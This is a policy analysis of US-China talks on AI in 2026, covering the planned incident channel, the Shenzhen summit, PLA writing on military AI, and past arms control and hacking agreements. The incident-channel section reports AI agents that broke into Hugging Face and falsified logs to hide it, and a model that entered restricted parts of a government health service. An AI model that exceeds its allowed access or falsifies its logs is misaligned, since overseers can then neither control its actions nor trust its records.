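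A larger difference later emerged over the dialogue's purpose. Bessent expected the talks to cover pre-release testing and human control of the technology, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the September agreement listed neither. On paper, Beijing agreed only to exchange views, though it may have accepted both subjects in private.

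The September commitments oblige the two governments to meet and to set up a line of communication for AI incidents, but they do not require any company or army to change its AI systems. The official wording therefore does not support the claim in some press accounts that the two countries had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI.

By 28 September, Beijing was calling its dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

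### What the incident channel needs

A channel between two governments is useful only if someone has something to report, knows they must report it and can reach a person who understands it. According to EconoTimes, by mid-November the governments had not published who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or how either side should respond to an alert.

Recent accidents show why both governments want one. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model also entered closed parts of an Australian government health statistics service, although the company found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked what would happen if such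 agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. Neither government has an established way to assure the other that it is not under deliberate attack.

Kyle Chan of Brookings gave VOA the example of an AI system that accidentally carries out a cyberattack and shuts down a hospital. The hospital could be in Ohio and the system could belong to a company in Hangzhou.

The company would first have to tell the Chinese government. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, Beijing might learn about the attack only when Washington used the channel to accuse it, too late to use the channel to warn Washington. Even a strict reporting rule works only if the company notices the attack in time, which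 is harder when agents falsify their logs.

Chinese officials would then have to decide whether the case was serious enough to pass on. Triolo expects one trigger to be an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Under Triolo's trigger, Beijing would report the intrusion before the hospital's systems failed, but the two governments might exchange so many alerts that officials stopped reading them carefully. Chan's threshold would reserve the line for emergencies, but some warnings would come too late.

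The threshold would also have to specify which kinds of event count. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Governments have a reason to report the first kind, because an unreported accident could be mistaken for an attack. They have no reason to report their own attacks, although they might use the line to ask about a suspected attack. The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times whether a stolen model or a market crash would also qualify.

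Triolo thinks that answering alerts would probably require dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. He Lifeng and Bessent lead the talks, but neither has model testers on staff to read an alert overnight. Sisson added that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both countries' leaders quickly, so the technical staff would need a way to alert them without going through several ministries.

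The last requirement is to protect the information in the alert. A full description of the Ohio attack would include which model did it, how it got in and which weakness it used, all of which would be useful to American intelligence. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful in a period of tension, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. A short message might be enough at first, such as "the system is ours, nobody ordered this, and we are shutting it down," though the American side would still have to decide whether to believe it.

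Beijing has agreed to the channel in principle, but its willingness to make it work is harder to judge. Each of these steps requires Beijing to admit a failure to a rival, and American officials have not announced solutions of their own. Publishing a threshold and naming the offices at each end would be stronger evidence of the governments' commitment than another summit statement.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

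Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen. Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had issued new rules on remote access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* described the hospitality as perhaps Beijing's best strategy for keeping the dispute from getting worse.

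The two governments gave different accounts of what their leaders had agreed about AI. In the Xinhua report, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) followed, Xi urged both countries to coordinate against safety risks and repeated his formula about human control of AI in general. The Foreign Ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

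Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He went on to speak of "major military actions" and, later in the interview, of launching a "major military operation". The first wording would require human involvement even when a drone chooses which truck to follow, while the later ones would require it only for something much larger.

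No public text makes clear which he meant. Centrum.cz asked whether one person's approval of a whole operation would be enough, or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

The mismatch has at least two possible explanations. Xi may have accepted Bessent's military version in the meeting but kept it out of the Chinese account, perhaps because the PLA had not worked out what it would mean in practice. Or Xi may have repeated his usual statement about human control, and the Americans took it to include weapons. The second explanation is somewhat more likely because Beijing did publish the military commitment it accepted in Lima. But that nuclear commitment was narrower and easier to accept in public,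 so the comparison is not conclusive.

Military officials could define the terms at meetings they already hold. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists a two-day session in Washington at the start of November on crisis communication and one in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November on unsafe encounters at sea. The reported topics did not include AI. A separate memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly, partly because US administration officials disagree about it.

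Trump said that he and Xi both wanted regulations on AI, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. On the same trip, he told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two statements are compatible if he meant that each country should write its own rules, but an AI agreement would then have nothing to enforce.

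### The exchange due in November, and Miami

In September the governments promised to hold another exchange on AI in November. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that they had scheduled it for 27 November and were preparing it under the trade mechanism. Officials had been settling the agenda and participants online and in person. On 24 November the Chinese business outlet Caixin published a commentary by Gilad Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, with a caption that still described the dialogue as due that month.

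It is unclear whether the meeting took place. No report of it seems to have appeared by early December, and neither government is known to have announced a postponement. Officials may have met without publicity, or missed the date. They could also claim that the Shenzhen summit counted, since Bessent had said beforehand that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue. VOA's experts had set a modest standard for success. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was a first conversation about how each country sees the risks. If the meeting was delayed, the most likely causes are the dispute over chips and the dialogue's dependence on the trade calendar, but that is a guess.

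The quarrel continued on 4 December, when Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned Washington against building a "technological iron curtain" with export controls (News, *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls*, 2026).

Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The known agenda is trade: according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, the leaders appear to have left the tariff cuts and the future of the truce, which runs until 10 January, for that meeting. Neither government appears to have announced an AI item. They could easily add one, since AI is now part of the trade consultations. If the leaders needed results to announce, a date or a membership list for the dialogue would be a natural choice.

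### What China has accepted, and what nobody has offered

China's position changed between 2024 and 2026, though less than one might expect from the number of summits. At Geneva it sent diplomats and objected to chip controls. By September 2026 it had put a vice premier in charge of the talks and accepted a duty to communicate about incidents, although the controls remained in place. So it has not made relief from the controls a condition for talking about AI. A *China Daily* editorial of 12 November supported the AI talks but complained that Washington was promoting cooperation while restricting technology exports.

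Everything China has accepted so far leaves its companies free to build more capable models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that China is behind in AI but near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. His explanation fits the record and implies that Beijing would also refuse a US proposal to cap development.

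The record is not enough to confirm that prediction, because the American side has turned down limits too. Trump has dismissed warnings of catastrophic risk from AI as a "hoax", and in Shenzhen he rejected global rules. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve talks, but considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Washington also rejected the one trade that might have shown what China would concede for relief from chip controls. It had a serious reason, since it would have had difficulty checking China's promises or recovering the hardware it gave up.

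American policy could change. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA. She does not speak for the government, and a pause that applied only to American companies would not commit China to anything.

The dialogue itself offers a more immediate test. Abiri proposed in Caixin that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent has already asked for an exchange on a similar subject, testing before release. If Chinese officials agreed that certain tests should be compulsory in both countries, they would be accepting a condition on their own companies for the first time in these talks. Washington would have to accept the same condition, and its own testing scheme is still voluntary.

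## Military writings on AI and arms control

The PLA would have to implement any limit on military AI, yet it has played little visible part in the talks with Washington. Chinese officers and defence engineers write about AI mostly in professional journals that they expect only other Chinese specialists to read. Most want the PLA to use far more AI, but many doubt that the technology is ready for war.

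### What the PLA wants from AI

Chinese doctrine divides the PLA's development into three overlapping phases. Mechanization gave it modern vehicles and weapons, informatization linked them through computer networks, and "intelligentization" (智能化) applies AI and related technologies to fighting. At the 2017 Party Congress, Xi told the PLA to speed up intelligentization. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the PLA had still published no official guidance on how it would fight an "intelligentized" war. Bresnick thinks the definitions are vague on purpose.

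AI appeals to the Chinese military partly as a chance to catch up with the United States. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors "on the curve", as a racing driver passes a faster car on a bend. The military writers Bresnick read expect AI to merge data from many sensors, find targets, help commanders decide faster and coordinate swarms of drones. They think it will eventually take most people off the battlefield.

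The PLA's purchases are firmer evidence of its priorities. Earlier CSET research found that the PLA was buying AI for intelligence analysis, information warfare, logistics, navigation, target recognition and predicting equipment failures. CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* describes a later study of 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. Established defence companies were the leading suppliers, but newer suppliers and research institutions were also important. Contract notices show what the PLA buys but reveal little about whether the equipment works or what orders would govern its use, and they are unlikely to include the most secret projects.

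### What its authors worry about

Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and analysed 59 of them closely. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59, staff of defence companies and institutes wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Most of the other 11 listed no affiliation.

A neural network can label a ship as hostile without giving a reason that an officer could check. Some authors fear that soldiers will therefore ignore good advice from AI, while others fear that soldiers will rely on it too much and escalate a conflict by accident. One article warned specifically against using such opaque systems in nuclear command or early warning.

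China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI. Its exercises are less intense than real fighting, and an AI system trained on them might behave differently in battle. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still keeps some of its data on paper. PLA media have also called the availability and interpretability of the data "poor", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT*.

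**Loss of command.** An enemy could corrupt the training data, tamper with the algorithms or take over a weapon, and the PLA might not know anyone had entered its networks. Several authors connect loss of control with escalation between great powers. Takagi (2025) writes in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* that in other writings, too, PLA theorists acknowledge the danger of machines acting beyond human control.

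The authors mostly propose technical fixes for these problems, such as simulated data, common standards and more testing. They rarely call for restraint, and Bresnick identifies only one expert who explicitly urges caution in applying military AI. Some of the proposed fixes would even weaken human control. Because radio hardly works under water and an enemy can jam it in the air, some authors want drones that can act without a link to their operators.

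Bresnick chose his 59 articles because they discuss obstacles, so they cannot show how common these doubts are in the PLA. His search terms paired AI with words such as "deterrence", "strategic stability" and "weapon", which probably favoured authors already interested in escalation. He does not claim that these writers influence policy, and people working on secret projects could not have written about them. The sample ends in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, so the articles' complaints about AI's weak reasoning describe older systems. The shortage of combat data is harder to fix with better models.

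Still, the articles were meant for Chinese specialists, and their writers had little reason to invent weaknesses to mislead foreign readers. They are good evidence that, at least in 2022, people inside the defence system could discuss the dangers of military AI without appearing disloyal.

### Who can speak for the PLA

The purges have since made open discussion riskier. Between 11 and 27 November 2025, the army's newspaper *PLA Daily* ran eight commentaries on political rectification and corruption, according to SinoInsider's *PLA Daily lays groundwork for purge of Jiang era ‘residue toxins’* (2025). In one, the newspaper told the PLA to hold itself to stricter standards than local governments do. The series was not about AI, but an officer who publishes a list of the PLA's technical failings in this climate may worry about how his superiors will read it. Bresnick warned in 2024 that self-censorship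 could distort the journals. If PLA authors stop writing about unreliable AI, they may still be worried about it.

The purges have also left few people with the standing to say what the PLA would accept. Zhang Shengmin, Xi's only remaining colleague on the Central Military Commission, is a discipline official. American officials could meet other Chinese officers, but those officers would have good reason to repeat Xi's published phrases. Xi can commit the PLA himself, but he would have fewer senior commanders to tell him which limits his forces could accept.

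Chinese diplomats' statements are a poor substitute for the military's own writings. The Jamestown Foundation's *A Force for Cyber Anarchy or Cyber Order?*, a study of PLA views on rules for cyberspace, found that military strategists' views often differed appreciably from China's diplomatic positions. Some strategists, including researchers at PLA academies, did accept the need for basic rules and some form of arms control in cyberspace.

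### Why the Party's army might want people in control

The PLA's first duty is to obey the Party, and a weapon that starts fights on its own is outside the Party's control. If a Chinese drone swarm fired on an American ship without orders, it could start a war that Xi had not chosen. Party leaders would dislike that risk regardless of American arguments about AI safety.

Commanders have a more personal reason for caution, because an officer who followed an AI system's mistaken advice might have to explain himself to the investigators who have already removed many of his superiors. Bresnick suggests in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the PLA's centralised decision-making may also inhibit its use of AI that advises commanders. Such tools are most useful when officers near the fighting can act on the advice at once.

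Distrust of his generals could also make a leader welcome AI that shows him the battlefield without their help. Xi could therefore favour AI that informs top leaders while restricting AI that acts on its own.

The Party cares most that its leaders decide whether to fight, whereas the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. If Xi approved an operation in advance and machines then chose each target, the Party would still control the army, but many people would doubt that anyone controlled the strikes.

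Outside nuclear launch, the military case against limits on AI is mostly about speed. Michael O'Hanlon, a Brookings military analyst, expects AI to be indispensable against a barrage of hundreds or thousands of missiles and drones, because people could not assign interceptors quickly enough. He is describing a Chinese attack on Taiwan, Okinawa or Guam, but says the United States could attack China with comparable firepower. PLA air defence officers would then have the same problem, and requiring a person to approve every shot would make their defences much weaker. The PLA also has a second reason to refuse limits, because it wants to overtake the United States and a limit that froze the present balance would prevent that.

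### Arms control as "struggle"

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire predicts that Beijing would view any agreement to limit its AI as a form of arms control and therefore distrust it. He bases this partly on PLA writings. He says leading PLA strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and partly blame the Soviet Union's decline on its concessions to Washington. A Chinese officer who believed this would see a compromise on AI as a threat to the Party's survival.

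Hiim and Trøan (2021), in *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control*, trace the "struggle" claim to the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative book by the PLA's Academy of Military Science. In the excerpts translated for the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Chinese Military Updates Chinese Nuclear Strategy* (2015), the book describes nuclear arms control as an important means for the great nuclear powers to defend their superiority and weaken their rivals. It says China should choose its tactics in this "struggle" according to what serves its security and development. The Chinese word (斗争) is less alarming than "struggle" sounds in English, because the Party uses it for many kinds of political contest, including diplomacy.

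On the same page, the authors write that arms control helps to prevent nuclear war, limit its destruction and save money. They say it is consistent with China's nuclear policy and that China should do its part. They object mainly to the timing. Because China's nuclear forces were small, limits would affect them more, so the authors advised building up first to bargain from a stronger position later.

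If China applied this reasoning to AI, it would refuse limits while it is behind and reconsider once it has caught up. That fits McGuire's forecast for the present, but fits less well with the idea that the PLA rejects arms control on principle.

McGuire names no text for the Soviet example, and none of the 21 translated passages mentions Soviet concessions. One passage gives a different account of the Cold War, in which Washington and Moscow became more restrained after they realised that nobody could win a nuclear war. Other PLA writers may well have blamed arms control for the Soviet decline, and McGuire may have read them while in government. Without those texts, nobody can tell how many officers hold this view or how senior they are.

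Some Chinese authors have drawn the opposite lesson from the same history. Wu Riqiang, a nuclear specialist at Renmin University in Beijing, argues that the Cuban missile crisis and a series of false alarms showed both superpowers how close they had come to disaster, and that the agreements that followed largely kept the world stable. Ge Jun, a PLA officer and researcher, has urged Beijing to pursue confidence-building measures with Washington like those of the Cold War. According to a summary by CSIS, he recommends using private channels, making roughly equal concessions and cooperating in other areas first. McGuire thinks China's leaders lack the fear that the Cuban crisis gave the superpowers, though Wu's article shows that Chinese experts have at least studied the crisis.

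Ge and Wu are at odds with the trend among Chinese experts, though. Hiim and Trøan reviewed a decade of Chinese expert assessments and found that scepticism about arms control hardened during Trump's first term. Many analysts saw American calls for talks as a trap to lock in nuclear superiority and win the moral high ground. Zhao (2018), in *Why China Is Worried About the End of the INF Treaty*, reported a view often heard in Beijing that the other big powers support arms control only in words. People who held this view believed that Russia and the United States had both long been secretly preparing to leave the INF Treaty, which banned their land-based missiles of medium and intermediate range.

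Hiim and Trøan judged that an agreement on nuclear weapons alone was almost impossible, because Chinese strategists worry as much about American missile defences and precision weapons. The PLA might treat AI the same way. In return for accepting a serious limit on AI, it could demand concessions on American weapons that have little to do with AI.

### The white paper and autonomous weapons

The government sounds more open to AI arms control than the strategists do. On 27 November 2025, China's State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, the government's first separate white paper on arms control in twenty years. *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (Mokry 2025) compares it with the 1995 and 2005 editions. The new edition has a chapter on outer space, cyberspace, AI and technology controls, in which Beijing presents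 itself as a leader in writing the rules. The white paper says that military AI "must remain under human control at all times" and calls for an international framework to govern it, better risk prevention, and ethics training in the armed forces.

Mokry concludes that Beijing uses risk reduction and selective transparency to appear responsible while avoiding limits that would bind both sides equally. She expects it to resist any cap on its growing nuclear forces. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*, thinks greater openness about those forces was never likely. The 2013 strategy book gives a military reason for the secrecy, arguing that even a small force deters better if an enemy has to guess how many weapons China has and when it would retaliate. Officers who think this way would be slow to explain to Americans how they use AI.

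Taken literally, "at all times" would rule out many of the drones that PLA authors want. China's position on autonomous weapons shows that it means something looser. At United Nations talks in Geneva in 2018, China supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on their development. Its position paper listed five features of such weapons:

- enough explosive or other means to kill
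- no human intervention or control during the whole task
- no way to stop the weapon once it has started
- killing regardless of conditions and targets
- learning by itself in ways that exceed human expectations

In 2022 China proposed separating unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones, which could be highly autonomous as long as people were able to suspend them at any time. Almost no army would want a weapon that fits the unacceptable category. A drone or swarm that chooses and attacks its own targets would still count as "under human control" if its operator could call it back. It is also unclear how operators would suspend a submarine drone that they cannot contact.

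China has also been cautious at international summits on military AI. It endorsed the general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. It did not endorse the more detailed document from Seoul in September 2024, or the February 2026 declaration from A Coruña, Spain, which the United States also declined to sign. Beijing prefers to write such rules at the United Nations, so its decision not to sign does not prove that it objects to the documents' content. Two months after his government declined to join dozens of countries in endorsing the longer Seoul text, Xi agreed with Biden on a single clear sentence affirming human control over nuclear launch.

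### Extending the nuclear principle

Some Chinese scholars want to build on that sentence. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University's security studies centre suggests persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt it. He would also extend it to "other strategic systems with high deterrence potential", a term he leaves to Track 2 dialogues to define. The definition could cover long-range conventional missiles or anti-satellite weapons, and the PLA would fight hard over each system included.

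Sun calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications "unrealistic" and says both countries should consider the technology's possible benefits. The 2013 strategy book helps explain why the PLA would agree. It calls for better early warning and faster response, and allows for China launching its missiles after confirming an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. That would leave China's leaders only minutes to decide. AI that sorted real attacks from false alarms would be very tempting, although a mistake by the system could lead a human leader to order a launch.

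Sun proposes dividing nuclear systems and possible conflicts into steps, assessing the risk at each one and agreeing on red lines. For example, negotiators might let AI predict when a missile needs repair but forbid it from sending a launch order. Early warning would probably be the hardest step for them, because using AI in it could both prevent an accidental war and cause one.

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Sisson), a joint paper from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, Sun argues that people must approve or supervise AI when it is used in nuclear command or to identify targets for lethal attack. He thinks AI for surveillance and logistics could gradually run with much less oversight. He also warns that the human role is often a formality that gives people little real chance to intervene. His standard is therefore much stricter than China's official one, under which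 the power to suspend a weapon would be enough.

Other Chinese scholars are less hopeful. Qi (2026), who teaches at Peking University, writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that neither country is willing, or likely, to give up an advantage in military AI on its own initiative. Qi considers tactical weapons and their support systems one of the most direct and intense areas of competition. Sun's rule on targeting would cover these systems. Qi suggests a more modest step, a military channel for checking whether a dangerous AI anomaly is real, faked or spreading. Each side would send only basic facts, such as when the problem began, what it affected and how that side was containing it.

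### Is nuclear launch the only case?

McGuire doubts that the nuclear promise can serve as a model. He says nuclear launch is likely a "class of one" because he sees no other military capability in which both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

His argument overstates what the two countries gave up in the nuclear case. At Lima the two presidents agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not exclude AI from a whole capability, and Sun expects both armies to use it elsewhere in their nuclear systems. Other promises of that kind might also be possible, and the better test is whether any of them would restrict both armies as little.

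Edelman writes in *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* that serious defence officials in each capital had suspected the other side of using AI in or close to nuclear launch decisions. Years of unofficial dialogue and some quiet diplomacy then helped to produce the nuclear promise. This history suggests looking for further agreements where, as in this case, each government fears the other's use of AI more than it wants to use AI itself.

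Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief who contributed to the Brookings paper, lists several limits that might meet this condition. One is a pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command systems. China should find this attractive, since its strategists have long feared for the survival of their smaller nuclear force. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University has proposed a similar ban on autonomous attacks. However, Sun points out that the same missiles and satellite links often serve both nuclear and conventional missions. Either side might therefore break the pledge in the first hours of a war while trying to disable ordinary communications.

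Kahl also suggests that a person should have to authorise any use of weapons when the two forces meet in peacetime, such as when a Chinese fighter intercepts an American patrol plane. Both armies could accept this without weakening their plans for war, and the Party has its own reasons to keep such decisions away from machines. A promise not to fake each other's official messages with AI would be similarly easy to accept, because both leaders need to know that a call during a crisis is genuine.

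None of these ideas has become a commitment. The only official claim of a wider commitment is Bessent's account of the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, which no published Chinese text confirms. McGuire is probably right about AI that would help either side win a war, such as AI for targeting, missile defence and drone swarms. He is less convincing about narrow rules for peacetime encounters, where a machine's mistake could start a war that neither government wants.

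## Past agreements and crisis hotlines

China has accepted limits on its security forces before, with mixed results. It ended its declared nuclear tests in 1996 and has let foreign inspectors into its chemical plants since the late 1990s. In 2015 it promised not to hack foreign companies for commercial gain, and American officials say it later broke that promise. Unlike speeches and journal articles, these cases show what Beijing did after it had agreed to something.

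### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. China signed it on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report from Stanford University's centre for international security, says the treaty talks were the first important multilateral disarmament negotiations that China took part in from beginning to end. The report says Beijing wanted to show that it was adapting to a worldwide trend towards cooperation and nuclear arms reduction.

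Outsiders suggested less flattering motives. According to an opinion article in The Japan Times (1999), some commentators credited international pressure and others pointed to Japan's moves to suspend part of its aid to China. The writer guessed that China expected a technical breakthrough that would make further tests unnecessary. The timing fits that guess, because China carried out its last declared test on 29 July 1996, eight weeks before it signed. The leadership under Jiang Zemin did make the PLA and the weapons laboratories give up the most direct way to prove a new warhead, but only after they had finished a series of tests.

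Neither China nor the United States has ratified the nuclear test ban treaty. After the US Senate rejected it in 1999, the Chinese arms control official Sha Zukang said that China would neither test nor otherwise violate the treaty before its own legislature ratified it, according to The Independent. In 2010 the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* page still promised to promote ratification. The delay prevents on-site inspections. The treaty provides for these and a monitoring network, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, but inspections can begin only once it enters into force, so nobody can yet demand to see the Chinese test site at Lop Nur.

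That matters because Washington now accuses China of cheating. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, alleged that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons (Liang, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, 2026). His colleague Christopher Yeaw cited a magnitude 2.75 event, recorded by a station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles from Lop Nur, and saw very little chance that it was anything but an explosion. But Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian monitoring organisation, told NPR that the signal was consistent with an explosion but weak, and that a natural cause was still possible (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

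The CTBTO (2026), which runs the monitoring network, detected two very small events 12 seconds apart. Its network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these were far smaller. China's ambassador in Vienna cited the CTBTO's findings when he rejected the accusation, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* also found no signs of a test on that date. It added that if Washington was right, China must have "decoupled" the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the United States has since blown up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to detect such tests.

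China has therefore very probably kept its promise for thirty years as far as large tests are concerned, but outsiders cannot determine whether it has conducted very small ones. A cap on the computing power used to train AI would be similarly hard to verify just below the level inspectors could detect. The dispute has not ended contact. American officials were pressing Beijing about the suspected tests in confidential talks in September 2026, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026), which relayed a Wall Street Journal report.

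### Chemical weapons and foreign inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that China can accept inspection. The treaty bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. China signed it in January 1993 and ratified it on 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States and four days before it took effect.

Beijing had good reasons to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Japanese forces had left large numbers of chemical weapons in China during the Second World War, and the treaty obliged Japan to destroy them. Members also restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay outside, which would have hurt China's growing chemical industry. The weapons the PLA gave up added little to a force that already had nuclear weapons. The government started preparing before the national legislature approved ratification. In 1995 the State Council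 issued rules that placed the relevant chemicals under state supervision, so Chinese officials would know which plants to declare.

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention regularly visit declared sites, and China has received hundreds of these visits. The treaty lets the host protect secrets through "managed access". Staff can cover equipment, put away papers unrelated to chemical weapons and turn off computer displays, as long as the inspectors can still check what they came to check. Any member can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another member's undeclared site. No government used that right in the treaty's first quarter-century, so China has never had to open a secret military site at a rival's request.

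No inspection has publicly established that China broke the treaty. But the US State Department has questioned in its compliance reports whether China declared all its past activities, and has raised concerns about Chinese research on toxins and drug-based agents with possible military uses. Routine visits to declared factories can't resolve such doubts.

Beijing has its own grievance about verification. In 1993 American officials insisted that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea before an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. Chinese negotiators could cite this precedent against any AI agreement that let American intelligence reports trigger an inspection.

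### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The understanding on hacking that Barack Obama and Xi reached in September 2015 is closer to AI in subject and involved the same Chinese leader. Each side promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give companies a competitive advantage. *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (Burke, 2021) notes that no Chinese leader had previously recognised the American distinction between hacking for profit and hacking for national security, and that both governments tacitly continued to accept the latter.

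Xi agreed under pressure. American prosecutors had charged five PLA officers with hacking in 2014, and in the summer of 2015 news reports suggested that Obama was about to impose sanctions, just before Xi's first state visit. Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, who oversaw China's domestic security agencies, to Washington, where officials from both countries negotiated until three in the morning on the last night of his trip. The American demand that China found hardest to accept was that Xi make the promise publicly, because China had always denied stealing anything. Two former US officials told the Los Angeles Times (2017) that the Chinese side gave in because it feared sanctions would spoil the visit.

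The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations, hold regular high-level meetings and set up a hotline, according to the CFR. Neither could inspect the other's hackers, so compliance could be judged only from the victims' networks. Much of the public evidence came from the security companies that protected those networks.

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), the best-known study, examined 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It counted 262 successful intrusions from early 2013 to mid-2016, including 182 into networks in the United States. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* reports that FireEye's monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. Dmitri Alperovitch of CrowdStrike, a competing firm, estimated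 that attacks on American companies fell by more than 90 percent in the eighteen months after the deal. MIT Technology Review reported that intelligence officials quietly agreed that attacks had declined.

The cause is harder to establish because the decline started more than a year before the promise. FireEye attributed it to Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American pressure. *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts* (Goldsmith, 2016) puts most weight on Xi's own aims. Some officers had been hacking for private profit, and on this view American indictments helped Xi by revealing what they were doing more than they pressured him to act.

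FireEye's figures are consistent with both explanations. Almost half of the decline came between April 2014 and July 2015, before the talks, which suggests internal causes. Goldsmith reads the company's chart as showing fewer than ten intrusions a month from the autumn of 2015, which would put much of the remaining decline around the time of the sanctions threat and the visit. FireEye thought China might have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity. The company could also count only the intrusions it detected. Segal and Laskai suggest in *A New Old Threat* that Beijing was moving the work from PLA units to more skilled hackers in the Ministry of State Security, who were harder to detect.

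How long the promise lasted is also disputed. *Careful what you wish for*, an analysis by the Australian security institute ASPI, found that only a limited share of the known Chinese intrusions after 2015 clearly violated it. In one clear case, involving the Chinese security firm Boyusec, American prosecutors charged three people with stealing from companies including Siemens and Trimble. The positioning technology stolen from Trimble had no military use. The two governments had reaffirmed the deal in October 2017, a month before those charges, but by March 2018 a US trade investigation had concluded that China was continuing its old practice, according to ASPI.

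In July 2018, James Lewis of CSIS said most people thought the deal was holding (Mitchell 2018, *CSIS' Lewis*). Four months later, a senior official at the National Security Agency said China was well beyond the deal's bounds. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Insurance Journal (2019) that Chinese hackers had started coming back by 2017 and were "back in full force" during 2018.

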